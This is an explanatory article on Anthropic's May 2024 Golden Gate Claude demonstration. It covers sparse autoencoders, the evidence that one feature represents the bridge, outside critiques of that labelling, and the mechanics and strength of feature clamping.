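# Golden Gate Claude: Anthropic's Public Feature-Clamping Demonstration of May 2024

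## What Golden Gate Claude was and the ideas needed to follow it

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic, that the public could talk to for about 24 hours in May 2024. On 21 May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that they had found millions of internal patterns in the model, which they call features. Many of these features seemed to stand for recognizable concepts, and one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. On 23 May, Anthropic released a version of the model with that feature held at an artificially high strength, whatever the topic of conversation. The model brought the bridge into most of its answers. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

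Understanding what Anthropic did requires knowing what a feature is, which requires a rough picture of how a language model computes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and 100 tokens come to roughly 75 words, according to *Terminology*, a glossary from UVA RC at the University of Virginia. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

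Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, the usual design for large language models. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's embedding, and sends the list through a stack of layers. Each layer is a block of arithmetic with its own settings, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The numbers that the layers compute, called activations, depend on the text that the model is processing.

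Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between tokens, so the list for the word "it" can include something about a bridge mentioned in the previous sentence. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It consists of many units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the simplest version, the neuron then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU.

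Neither sort of layer overwrites the list it receives. Each one adds its result to the list and passes the total on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. There is one such stream for every token, and after layer number $\ell$ it is simply

$$x_\ell = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell$$

where $x_0$ is the token's embedding and $o_1, o_2$ and so on are the outputs of the successive layers. After the last layer the model converts the final total into its scores for the next token. The stream does no processing of its own. It is the channel through which the layers communicate, and whatever one layer adds to it stays there for all the later ones unless some layer removes it. So a change to the stream halfway up the stack can affect everything the model computes from that point on.

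The stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Such a list of numbers can be treated as an arrow. Two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper, drawn from the origin to the point they specify, and in the same way $D$ numbers define an arrow in a space of $D$ dimensions. Lengths and angles work in that space much as they do on paper.

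### Neurons, directions and superposition

Searching for a single neuron that represents a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, mostly fails in language models, though it works in some other networks. Certain vision models, for example, have neurons that respond to curves and little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and we learn little from seeing that one is active. Each concept is also spread across many neurons, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the 2024 work.

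The residual stream is even harder to interpret number by number. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every layer's weights to match, and the model would behave exactly the same even though every number in the stream had changed. So there is no particular reason to expect the four-hundredth number, for example, to mean anything by itself.

The alternative is to look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers in the list. How far the activations extend along that direction gives the strength of the concept on that token. When several concepts are present at once, their contributions to the activations add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the case for this view, and its best-known example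 comes from older work on word embeddings. Subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The arithmetic makes sense if there is one direction for royalty and another for gender.

A feature is a direction in the activations that appears to represent a concept, with a strength that varies from token to token. A precise definition is difficult. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties of the input that humans can understand, but that would exclude concepts that a network had learned and people had not yet discovered. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

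Representing features as directions seems to pose a problem, because a space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at right angles to one another. The standard way to measure a feature's strength is to take the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists together number by number and adding up the results. If two features' directions are at right angles, the presence of one adds nothing to the measurement of the other. If they are not, each feature distorts the other's measurement, which is called interference. Yet a model that can discuss bridges, Korean grammar and tax law must surely use many more concepts than its stream has numbers.

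The superposition hypothesis proposes an answer to this problem, which is that networks use directions that are *almost* at right angles. The number of exactly perpendicular directions grows only in step with the number of dimensions, while the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially. Features that share a space this way interfere with each other slightly, but sparsity keeps the interference tolerable. Nearly all text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the same holds for most other concepts, so few features are present on any one token.

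The smallest possible case has two features and one dimension. The first feature pushes a single number up and the second pushes it down. A positive number is read as the strength of the first feature, and a negative number as the strength of the second. This goes wrong only when both features are present, which happens less often the rarer they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that reading the features back out with a ReLU loses a share of the variation that shrinks toward zero as the features become sparser, while using only weighted sums always loses at least half.

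Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart as seen from the center, so if each feature's vector has length 1, a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbors and about −0.81 on each of the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Subtracting 0.31 before applying it removes the false positive readings too, but also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

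We would expect to see polysemantic neurons if networks use superposition, but they do not prove that networks do, because even perpendicular feature directions produce mixed neurons when they do not line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without mentioning neurons. Under their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap but one can still read each feature back to within a stated error.

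### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses are true of Claude 3 Sonnet, each list of activations is the sum of a few arrows from an enormous collection. A researcher has only the sums and must work out the collection, a problem mathematicians call dictionary learning. There are far more unknown strengths than numbers to calculate them from, so many combinations of arrows would add up to the same total. Sparsity again makes the problem solvable, because very few of those combinations use only a handful of arrows.

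Finding the exact answer is still prohibitively hard, so Bricken and colleagues settled on an approximation, the sparse autoencoder, after trying several classic methods. They chose it partly because it can handle very large amounts of data, and partly because a stronger method might recover features that are in some sense present in the activations but that the model can't extract. A sparse autoencoder is built much like one of the model's MLP layers, so it should be able to extract about the same features.

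An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Here the input is the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet at its middle layer, one token at a time. Templeton and colleagues chose this spot partly because the residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so the work takes less compute, and partly because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They ran text through the model, recorded the activations, and rescaled them by a single constant so that their average squared length equaled $D$, the number of dimensions. The autoencoder was trained only on these recordings. It is a separate, much simpler network, and training it does not change the language model.

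Its first half, the encoder, takes a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for every feature. For feature number $i$ the formula is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

$\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}$ is a list of $D$ weights for that feature, and its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ measures how well the activations match those weights. The bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a single number added to this dot product. A negative bias acts as a threshold, like the 0.31 in the pentagon. The ReLU then sets anything below zero to zero, so a feature is either absent or present with some positive strength.

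The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ is the number of features, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$, again a list of $D$ numbers. The reconstruction is the sum of all the arrows, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a list $\mathbf{c}$ that is the same for every token. These decoder arrows are the feature directions that the method is meant to find.

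All the weights and biases start out close to arbitrary. Training adjusts them, little by little, so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\;\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert\;\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over all the recorded activations, and the double bars mean the length of an arrow. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalizes active features by adding up their strengths. The constant $\lambda$, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5, determines how much this penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error.

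An example shows why a penalty on total strength favors using few features. Suppose "bridge" and "San Francisco" each have an arrow of length 1, at right angles, and the two constantly appear together in equal measure in the training text. Rebuilding a point at distance 1 along the diagonal between them takes about 0.71 of each, for a total of 1.41. A single feature along the diagonal could rebuild the same point with a total of 1. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by giving frequent combinations their own arrows.

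The penalty includes the length of the decoder arrow because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink it to almost nothing by making all its arrows longer and the strengths smaller. For example, a strength of 6 on an arrow of length 1 rebuilds exactly the same thing as a strength of 0.06 on an arrow of length 100. With length included, both give a penalty of 6. In their 2023 work, the team instead forced every arrow to have length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the switch as probably the most important change to the method since then. The feature activations in the 2024 paper are strength multiplied by arrow length.

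Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The bridge feature comes from the largest, and its label in the paper, 34M/31164353, combines the autoencoder's size with the feature's serial number. The training doesn't specify bridges or any other concept, so the autoencoder produces only numbered directions. People name them afterward by examining the text on which each one is active and testing whether the name fits. The word "feature" can mean either the direction that the language model supposedly uses or the autoencoder's estimate of that direction. Anthropic could manipulate only the estimate.

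### Clamping, system prompts and fine-tuning

Clamping a feature means fixing it at a chosen strength while the model runs, whatever the input, so that the residual stream always carries the concept to later layers at that strength. A system prompt is text that a developer puts before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Fine-tuning, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes as further training of a pretrained model, changes the model's weights. When Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, it stressed that it had changed only the model's activations, without telling the model to pretend to be a bridge or training it on new data.

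## The evidence that the feature stood for the bridge

To justify naming feature 34M/31164353 "Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the bridge is reliably present in the text whenever the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that changing the feature's strength changes the model's behavior in a matching way. Showing the second requires an intervention such as clamping, because a feature could respond to the bridge every time and still have no influence on what the model writes. To test specificity, they ran text and pictures through the model, recorded where the feature became active, and checked whether those places were related to the bridge.

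### The three autoencoders

The three sparse autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions built from them explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the middle layer's activations (how widely they spread around their average). The features therefore left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained.

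Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million sample tokens. By that standard, about 2 percent of the features in the smallest autoencoder were dead, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest still had about 12 million live features, more than four times as many as the middle one.

An autoencoder tends to have features only for concepts that are common enough in its training text, and a larger one can cover rarer concepts. The team took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared how often each word occurred with whether it had a feature. The chance of finding a feature passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living features. For the largest autoencoder, that is a little less than once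 in 12 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them in that autoencoder.

The Golden Gate Bridge has its own feature in the largest autoencoder. In the smallest, the team describes a much broader feature for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the bridge along with the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel.

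Anthropic trained all three autoencoders on text similar to part of Claude 3 Sonnet's training data. This data included no images and none of the conversations between a human and an assistant that Anthropic uses for fine-tuning, although the public later encountered the bridge feature in chats of that kind.

### The strongest examples and the scores

With millions of features to search, the team usually gave the model a short prompt and checked which features were most active on a particular word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was 34M/31164353. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges (including the German *Königin-Luise-Brücke*), and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. So the autoencoder represents this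 one word as a mixture of several features, of which 34M/31164353 seems to be the one particular to this bridge.

The team then searched The Pile and Common Crawl, two large text collections often used in research, for the passages that activated the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues published five of the top 20. One describes a park next to the bridge, another mentions that the bridge was under constant protection, and a third compares it with something of a similar color. The other two are a plan to see the bridge before sunset and a bit of dialogue about a fort below it.

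All five passages contain the bridge's name, so they would look the same if the feature merely detected the words "Golden Gate Bridge". They also provide no evidence about the many passages that activate the feature only weakly.

To cover the whole range of strengths, the team needed a way of judging a large number of passages. In their 2023 work they had concentrated on features for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences, where a simple calculation can check whether a token belongs to the category. No such calculation can tell whether a passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, so they gave the job to Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family. It rated roughly 1,000 activations of the feature, drawn from the autoencoder's training data, on this scale:

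| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bridge is completely irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The bridge is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part far from the highlighted text |
| 2 | The bridge is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

When the feature was strongly active, Claude 3 Opus rated the passages as highly consistent with the label. At weaker activations, the feature also responded to related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments, and the scores fell. The researchers also checked some of the ratings by hand.

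Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for the fall. The model might use a feature's strength to represent confidence that the concept is present. Or the feature might be strongest for the bridge itself and weaker for related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. In either case, the label is basically right. But the autoencoder might also be failing to separate similar features cleanly, or overlapping directions might be interfering with one another inside Claude 3 Sonnet. The label might also be slightly wrong, mostly at low strengths. The scores don't show which of these explanations is correct.

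The bridge was one of four features that the team examined this way, along with brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The team chose them because their interpretations were straightforward, and said they were not representative of the autoencoders' features in general. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), called selection effects "an obvious danger" and noted that three of the four concern physical objects. Other features may therefore be less clear than the bridge feature, but this doesn't count against the bridge feature itself. The team also scored randomly chosen features on the same scale, and these were significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons from the preceding layer.

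### Other languages and images

The feature responded to text about the bridge in other languages, so it was not detecting only the English name. Templeton and colleagues tested it on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The feature was strongly active on every sentence, and in each one it had the highest average activation of any feature in the autoencoder.

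The Japanese and Greek sentences spell out the sound of the English name in their own scripts, so a feature for the English name alone might still respond to them. The Russian and Vietnamese sentences are a harder test because they translate the name, using their own words for "golden" and "gate", and the feature was active there too. This is good evidence that the feature responds to something more general than a string of letters, but the sample is small and the sentences are very similar, since each names the bridge and says what it is.

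Images are a harder test because the autoencoder was trained only on text. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts both pictures and text, and its middle layer computes activations for both. The team gave it a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and looked at which features became active. Some features were active on many pictures regardless of what they showed, so the team removed every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the strongest of those that remained. The next strongest were two features for places and things in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers, followed by one for descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

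The simplest explanation for this result is that Claude 3 Sonnet uses roughly the same direction to represent the bridge in photographs and in text, and that the autoencoder found this direction from text alone. Templeton and colleagues saw the result as a reason for optimism that features keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs, but called it very preliminary. They picked the example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the images don't show how often the feature responds to pictures of the bridge in general, or to pictures of other things.

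### Neighboring features

The tests so far concern where the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues also found evidence by comparing its direction with those of other features. They used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two directions. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Features close to the bridge feature stood for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, which is near the city, were somewhat further away. Features for tourist destinations with no geographical connection to the city, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. Anthropic's announcement of the research also lists some neighbors that aren't places: the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California governor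 Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake, and *Vertigo*, the Alfred Hitchcock film set in San Francisco.

Training doesn't reward the autoencoder for placing related features near each other, so the arrangement presumably reflects how Claude 3 Sonnet organizes these concepts. A feature whose neighbors stand for Alcatraz, the Presidio and the 1906 earthquake almost certainly has something to do with San Francisco. But we still need to look at the passages and pictures that activate it to tell whether it stands for the bridge or, say, the bay.

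The neighborhood also shows how an autoencoder's features depend on its size. The smallest autoencoder has a single San Francisco feature in this region. The middle one has two features in its place and the largest has eleven, each with a narrower meaning, a pattern the team calls feature splitting. The two larger autoencoders also have a group of earthquake features near the bridge, which has no counterpart in the same neighborhood of the smallest. How broad a feature is therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers chose to have, and an even larger autoencoder might have split the bridge feature too.

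### Text that the feature might miss

A feature can be perfectly specific and still miss most of what it is supposed to detect. A feature that was active on one in ten mentions of the bridge and on nothing else would fit its label every time it activated. Sensitivity is the proportion of relevant text on which a feature is active, and Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring it rigorously at scale.

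It is difficult to get a fair sample of text about the bridge, because anyone who writes or selects such text will favor certain kinds. The feature may also stand for something narrower than its label. If it represented the bridge as a sight for visitors, for example, it might be inactive on passages about the bridge's steel cables, even though they match the label. The team used the Wikipedia sentences as its basic check on sensitivity and left further investigation to future work.

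Aizi (2024), a researcher whose team had also worked on sparse autoencoders, suggested an easy further test in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. The test was to search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot how active the feature is each time. Aizi called this a test of specificity, but in the terms of Anthropic's paper it would measure sensitivity. If the feature often failed to respond to the bridge's own name, that would be an important limitation.

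Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a more general method. They had language models write new text resembling the passages that activate a feature, then tested whether the feature was active on the new text too. The method doesn't require a description of the feature, so a slightly wrong label can't affect the result. Many features that seemed easy to interpret had poor sensitivity, meaning they were often inactive on the new text, even when human judges confirmed that it resembled the original passages. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider, across seven varieties of autoencoder. The bridge feature comes from the widest of Anthropic's three autoencoders, so its strong response to six encyclopedia sentences doesn't prove that it responds to nearly every mention of the bridge.

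### The objection about weak activations

Aizi's main objection was that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" describes only a small part of what the feature does. He agreed that the feature corresponds to the bridge when it activates very strongly, but he estimated that less than 10 percent of its activations are that strong. He wrote that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active.

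He made the estimate by eye from Anthropic's chart of the feature's activations by strength, which also showed the scores from Claude 3 Opus. From the same chart, he concluded that the median activation falls on text that Claude 3 Opus had rated irrelevant. He compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid," which is true in extreme cases but leaves out most of what water is.

Aizi also thought Anthropic's way of presenting examples made the problem hard to see. Besides the strongest examples, the team's feature browser shows random samples from equal-width intervals between zero and the maximum activation. If there are ten intervals and 900 of a feature's 1,000 activations fall in the lowest one, a reader who sees the same number of examples from each interval will think strong and weak activations are about equally common. Aizi wanted Anthropic either to divide the activations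 into ten groups with the same number in each or to print each interval's share of the activations next to it.

Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite impression of the same results. He wrote that, for the four selected features, the match with the concept was "essentially total" when the activation was strong and substantial even when it was weak, and that failures often came from related concepts. Both writers worked only from the published material, and Aizi's figure is a rough reading of a graph. Aizi's claim is still more precise, because it covers how many activations occur at each strength as well as how well they match the concept.

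Even if Aizi is right, the feature could be very selective, because the bridge is a rare topic. As an invented example, suppose that one token in a million concerns the bridge and the feature is always active there, but it is also weakly active on one in every 100,000 other tokens. About ten of every eleven activations would then be irrelevant to the bridge, even though the feature was inactive on 99.999 percent of unrelated tokens. A feature can therefore have a high share of irrelevant activations and still identify the bridge extremely well, provided that it is more strongly active on real cases than on accidental ones, as the scores suggest it is.

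Templeton and colleagues had answered a version of the objection in their paper. They did not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they observed that rounding the weakest ones down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. They also argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behavior, and these are the ones that fit the label.

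One of Aizi's former co-authors made a similar argument in the comments under his notes. The commenter agreed that the strongest examples alone should not determine what a feature means, but said that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. A fairer measure would therefore be the feature's total strength on text about the bridge divided by its total strength on all text. For example, if a feature is active at strength 0.8 on ten passages about the bridge and at 0.05 on ninety others, only 10 percent of its activations concern the bridge, but these account for 64 percent of the total strength.

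The same commenter conceded that weak activations matter somewhat, and that this could be a problem. The model might use a feature's weak activations in some other computation, which nobody would discover by studying the strong ones. Weak activations of several features with harmless names might even represent something like deception. Aizi replied that this kind of limitation worried him. He suggested that, for interpretation, it might be best to pretend that features switch on only above about half of their maximum.

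Some of the paper's other results make it risky to ignore weak activations. In two worked examples, Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The correlation between how active a feature was and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. In one of the examples, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature for California was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, although 96 other features were more active across the prompt. A feature can therefore be important to an answer without being especially active. These results compare different features, so they are still consistent with the claim that any single feature matters more when it is more active.

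How much the objection matters depends on how the feature is used. Aizi's example was an alarm that shuts down an AI system whenever a feature for errors in code becomes active. Weak, irrelevant activations would set it off constantly, and raising the threshold to prevent this would make it miss some real errors. Steering avoids this problem because a feature clamped far above its normal maximum never enters the weak range. Aizi accepted that Golden Gate Claude and the paper had demonstrated the link between the feature and the bridge at strong activations.

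## How clamping the feature changed the model

The tests so far only measured the bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues then clamped it to see whether it also influences what Claude 3 Sonnet writes.

### The procedure

Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, after changing one feature's strength, would clamp that feature but also do a lot of damage. The reconstruction misses up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations, so the model would lose that information on every token. If it then gave a strange answer, nobody could tell whether the bridge feature or the missing information was responsible.

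Templeton and colleagues avoided this by keeping the part that the reconstruction misses. At the middle layer, they split the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ into the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the error $\mathbf{e}$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

They then changed the strength of only one feature in the reconstruction and added the error back unchanged. The remaining layers ran as usual on the new total. The team did this at every token position of every input, whether or not the text was related to the feature.

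A little algebra makes the procedure easier to picture. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be the bridge feature's activation on the current token and $\mathbf{d}$ its direction, as an arrow of length 1. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the rest of the reconstruction, meaning the contributions of all the other features plus the decoder's constant list. Finally, let $c$ be the value that the researchers choose. (This $c$ is a single number, unrelated to the constant list in the decoder formula.) The reconstruction before and after clamping is

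$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}' = c\,\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{r}$$

Adding the error back gives a new residual stream, $\mathbf{x}' = c\,\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{e}$. But $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{e}$ is just the original stream without the bridge feature's contribution, or $\mathbf{x} - f(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$. So

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(c - f(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}$$

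Clamping measures how strong the bridge feature already is on a token and adds enough of the bridge direction to reach the chosen value. The other features and the reconstruction error drop out of the formula, so it doesn't matter how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. The autoencoder supplies only the direction and the measurement of the feature's current strength.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature's maximum activation is 4 and the researchers clamp it at 10 times that, so $c = 40$. Clamping then adds 40 units of the bridge direction to a token where the feature's activation is 0 and 37 units to a token where it is 3, bringing both to 40.

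The cancellation is easy to check with a stream of only two numbers. Suppose the bridge direction is $(1, 0)$ and the original stream is $(5, 3)$. If the autoencoder gives the bridge feature a strength of 3 and the other features add up to $(1, 2)$, its reconstruction is $(4, 2)$ and the error is $(1, 1)$. Clamping the feature at 40 changes the reconstruction to $(41, 2)$, and adding the error back gives $(42, 3)$. This is the original stream plus 37 units of the bridge direction, which matches the formula.

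The researchers can choose any value for $c$, including zero or a negative number. With the same invented maximum of 4, the amounts are:

| Clamped value | Added where the strength was 0 | Added where the strength was 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (10 times the maximum) | 40 | 37 |
| 4 (the maximum) | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| −20 (−5 times the maximum) | −20 | −23 |

Clamping the feature at zero removes it wherever it was present. Clamping it to a negative value pushes the residual stream opposite to the feature's usual direction, which the autoencoder never does on its own because its encoder produces no negative strengths.

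Most text has nothing to do with the bridge, so $f(\mathbf{x})$ is usually zero and clamping adds the same 40 units to almost every token. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic's follow-up study on the same model, could therefore describe steering as adding a constant in the direction of a feature. The two descriptions differ only on tokens where the feature is already active. If its strength is already 3, adding 40 would give 43, while clamping gives 40.

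### The answers in the laboratory

The best-known result is the model's answer to the question "what is your physical form?" Claude 3 Sonnet normally answered that it was an AI model with no physical form. When the team clamped the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its physical form as "the iconic bridge itself". These quotes come from the shortened version of the answer that Anthropic published.

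The question is not about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had named the feature only from text and pictures that activated it, and they were now clamping it where it was inactive. The result could easily have failed to support the label. Clamping the feature might have had no effect, or it might have made the model talk about suspension cables or California in general.

The answer is also a sensible reply to the question. The model wrote grammatical English about its physical form and named the bridge where it would normally have mentioned being an AI model, rather than inserting the name at random. This suggests that the upper layers combined the added direction with the rest of the stream much as they would combine any other concept. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a feature that merely made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely could have had a similar effect.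 Once the model had followed "I am the" with the bridge's name, the rest of the answer would come fairly naturally.

Another feature, which responds to code functions that add numbers, provides better evidence that clamping can change more than word choice. The team gave the model a short function that multiplies two numbers, asked for its output when the inputs were 1 and 2, and clamped the addition feature at 5 times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Making words like "sum" more likely would not produce the number 3. The model seems to have processed the code as though the function added its inputs.

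The team also clamped a feature for errors in code. With the feature at 3 times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a program that had no errors. At −5 times the maximum, it ignored a misspelled variable name and predicted the output the program would have given without the misspelling.

For comparison with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the team clamped a transit-infrastructure feature from the smallest autoencoder. This feature responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. Clamping it at 5 times its maximum caused the model to mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have, a much milder change than claiming to be one. The lower strength might explain the difference, but so might the feature's broader meaning, and the team published no comparison of the two features at equal strength.

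### How the model's own text could add to the effect

The clamp acts at the middle layer, and information flows from lower layers to higher ones, so for any given text, the layers below the clamp compute exactly what they would in the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet. The clamp can affect those layers only by changing what the model writes, since each token becomes part of the input for the next one.

If an answer begins with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", the model generates each later token from a text whose speaker is a bridge. It would probably continue in the same way even without the clamp, since most texts are consistent with their openings. The model's own words could therefore reinforce the clamp's effect throughout an answer, and throughout a conversation if its earlier replies stay in the text. This might help explain why pushing the model toward the topic of the bridge led it to claim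 to be the bridge.

This is an inference from how language models generate text, and the laboratory examples don't test it. Louapre (2025) compares clamping with adding a constant in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to repeat the demonstration with an open model, and raises a related possibility. Adding a constant may drive activations too high if the tokens the model has just written have already raised them. Clamping prevents this for the clamped feature, which stays at 40 however much the model has written about the bridge. But text about the bridge will also activate the features for San Francisco, suspension bridges and famous landmarks, which the clamp doesn't limit.

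One could test this idea by giving the ordinary model the first sentence or two of a clamped answer and counting how often it mentions the bridge in the rest. If it mentioned the bridge nearly as often as the clamped model, the preceding text would account for most of the mentions after the opening.

### How strong the clamp had to be

Templeton and colleagues give clamped values as multiples of a feature's maximum activation on the autoencoder's training data. They usually tried values between −10 and 10. The strength needed for an interesting change varied by feature, and in most cases it was outside the range observed in the training data.

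"Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests that a clamped feature may have to be much stronger than usual to have the same effect because clamping changes only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, several features with related meanings tend to be active together. The word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, activates at least four related features besides the bridge feature, and the upper layers receive all of them at once.

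The clamp may also have been less extreme than its units imply. Because training penalizes feature strengths, sparse autoencoders systematically underestimate them, a problem known as shrinkage. If shrinkage made the recorded maximum of the bridge feature too low, 10 times that maximum was less than 10 times the true one. Templeton and colleagues discuss shrinkage as a limitation of their autoencoders but don't connect it with clamping.

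A clamp can also be too strong. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over. The paper doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that the added direction outweighs the rest of the stream. After the team's rescaling of the activations, a typical stream has length about $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. If $D$ were 10,000, another invented number, that length would be 100. Adding 40 units of a direction roughly at right angles to the rest increases the length to about 108, so most of the stream is still the original content. Adding 400 units increases it to about 412, and the original content is less than a quarter of that length.

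Transformers generally rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so a huge addition would shrink everything else that the upper layers receive. Those other contents distinguish one token from the next. If they become too small, the upper layers compute nearly the same thing at every position, which could well make the model repeat one token indefinitely.

The useful range seems to differ a lot between models. Louapre tested an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and found that the best strength was only about twice the feature's maximum activation. Going much higher almost always produced gibberish. He found it unclear how Anthropic could use 5 to 10 times the maximum without breaking the model.

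Part of the answer may be that the maximum is a poor unit for comparing different models. Louapre's feature had a maximum of 4.77, and a typical stream at that layer had a length of around 15, so ten times the maximum would be a vector about three times as long as the stream. If the bridge feature's maximum was small compared with the stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, the same multiple would be a much smaller change. Anthropic has not published $D$ for this model, so outsiders can't do the calculation.

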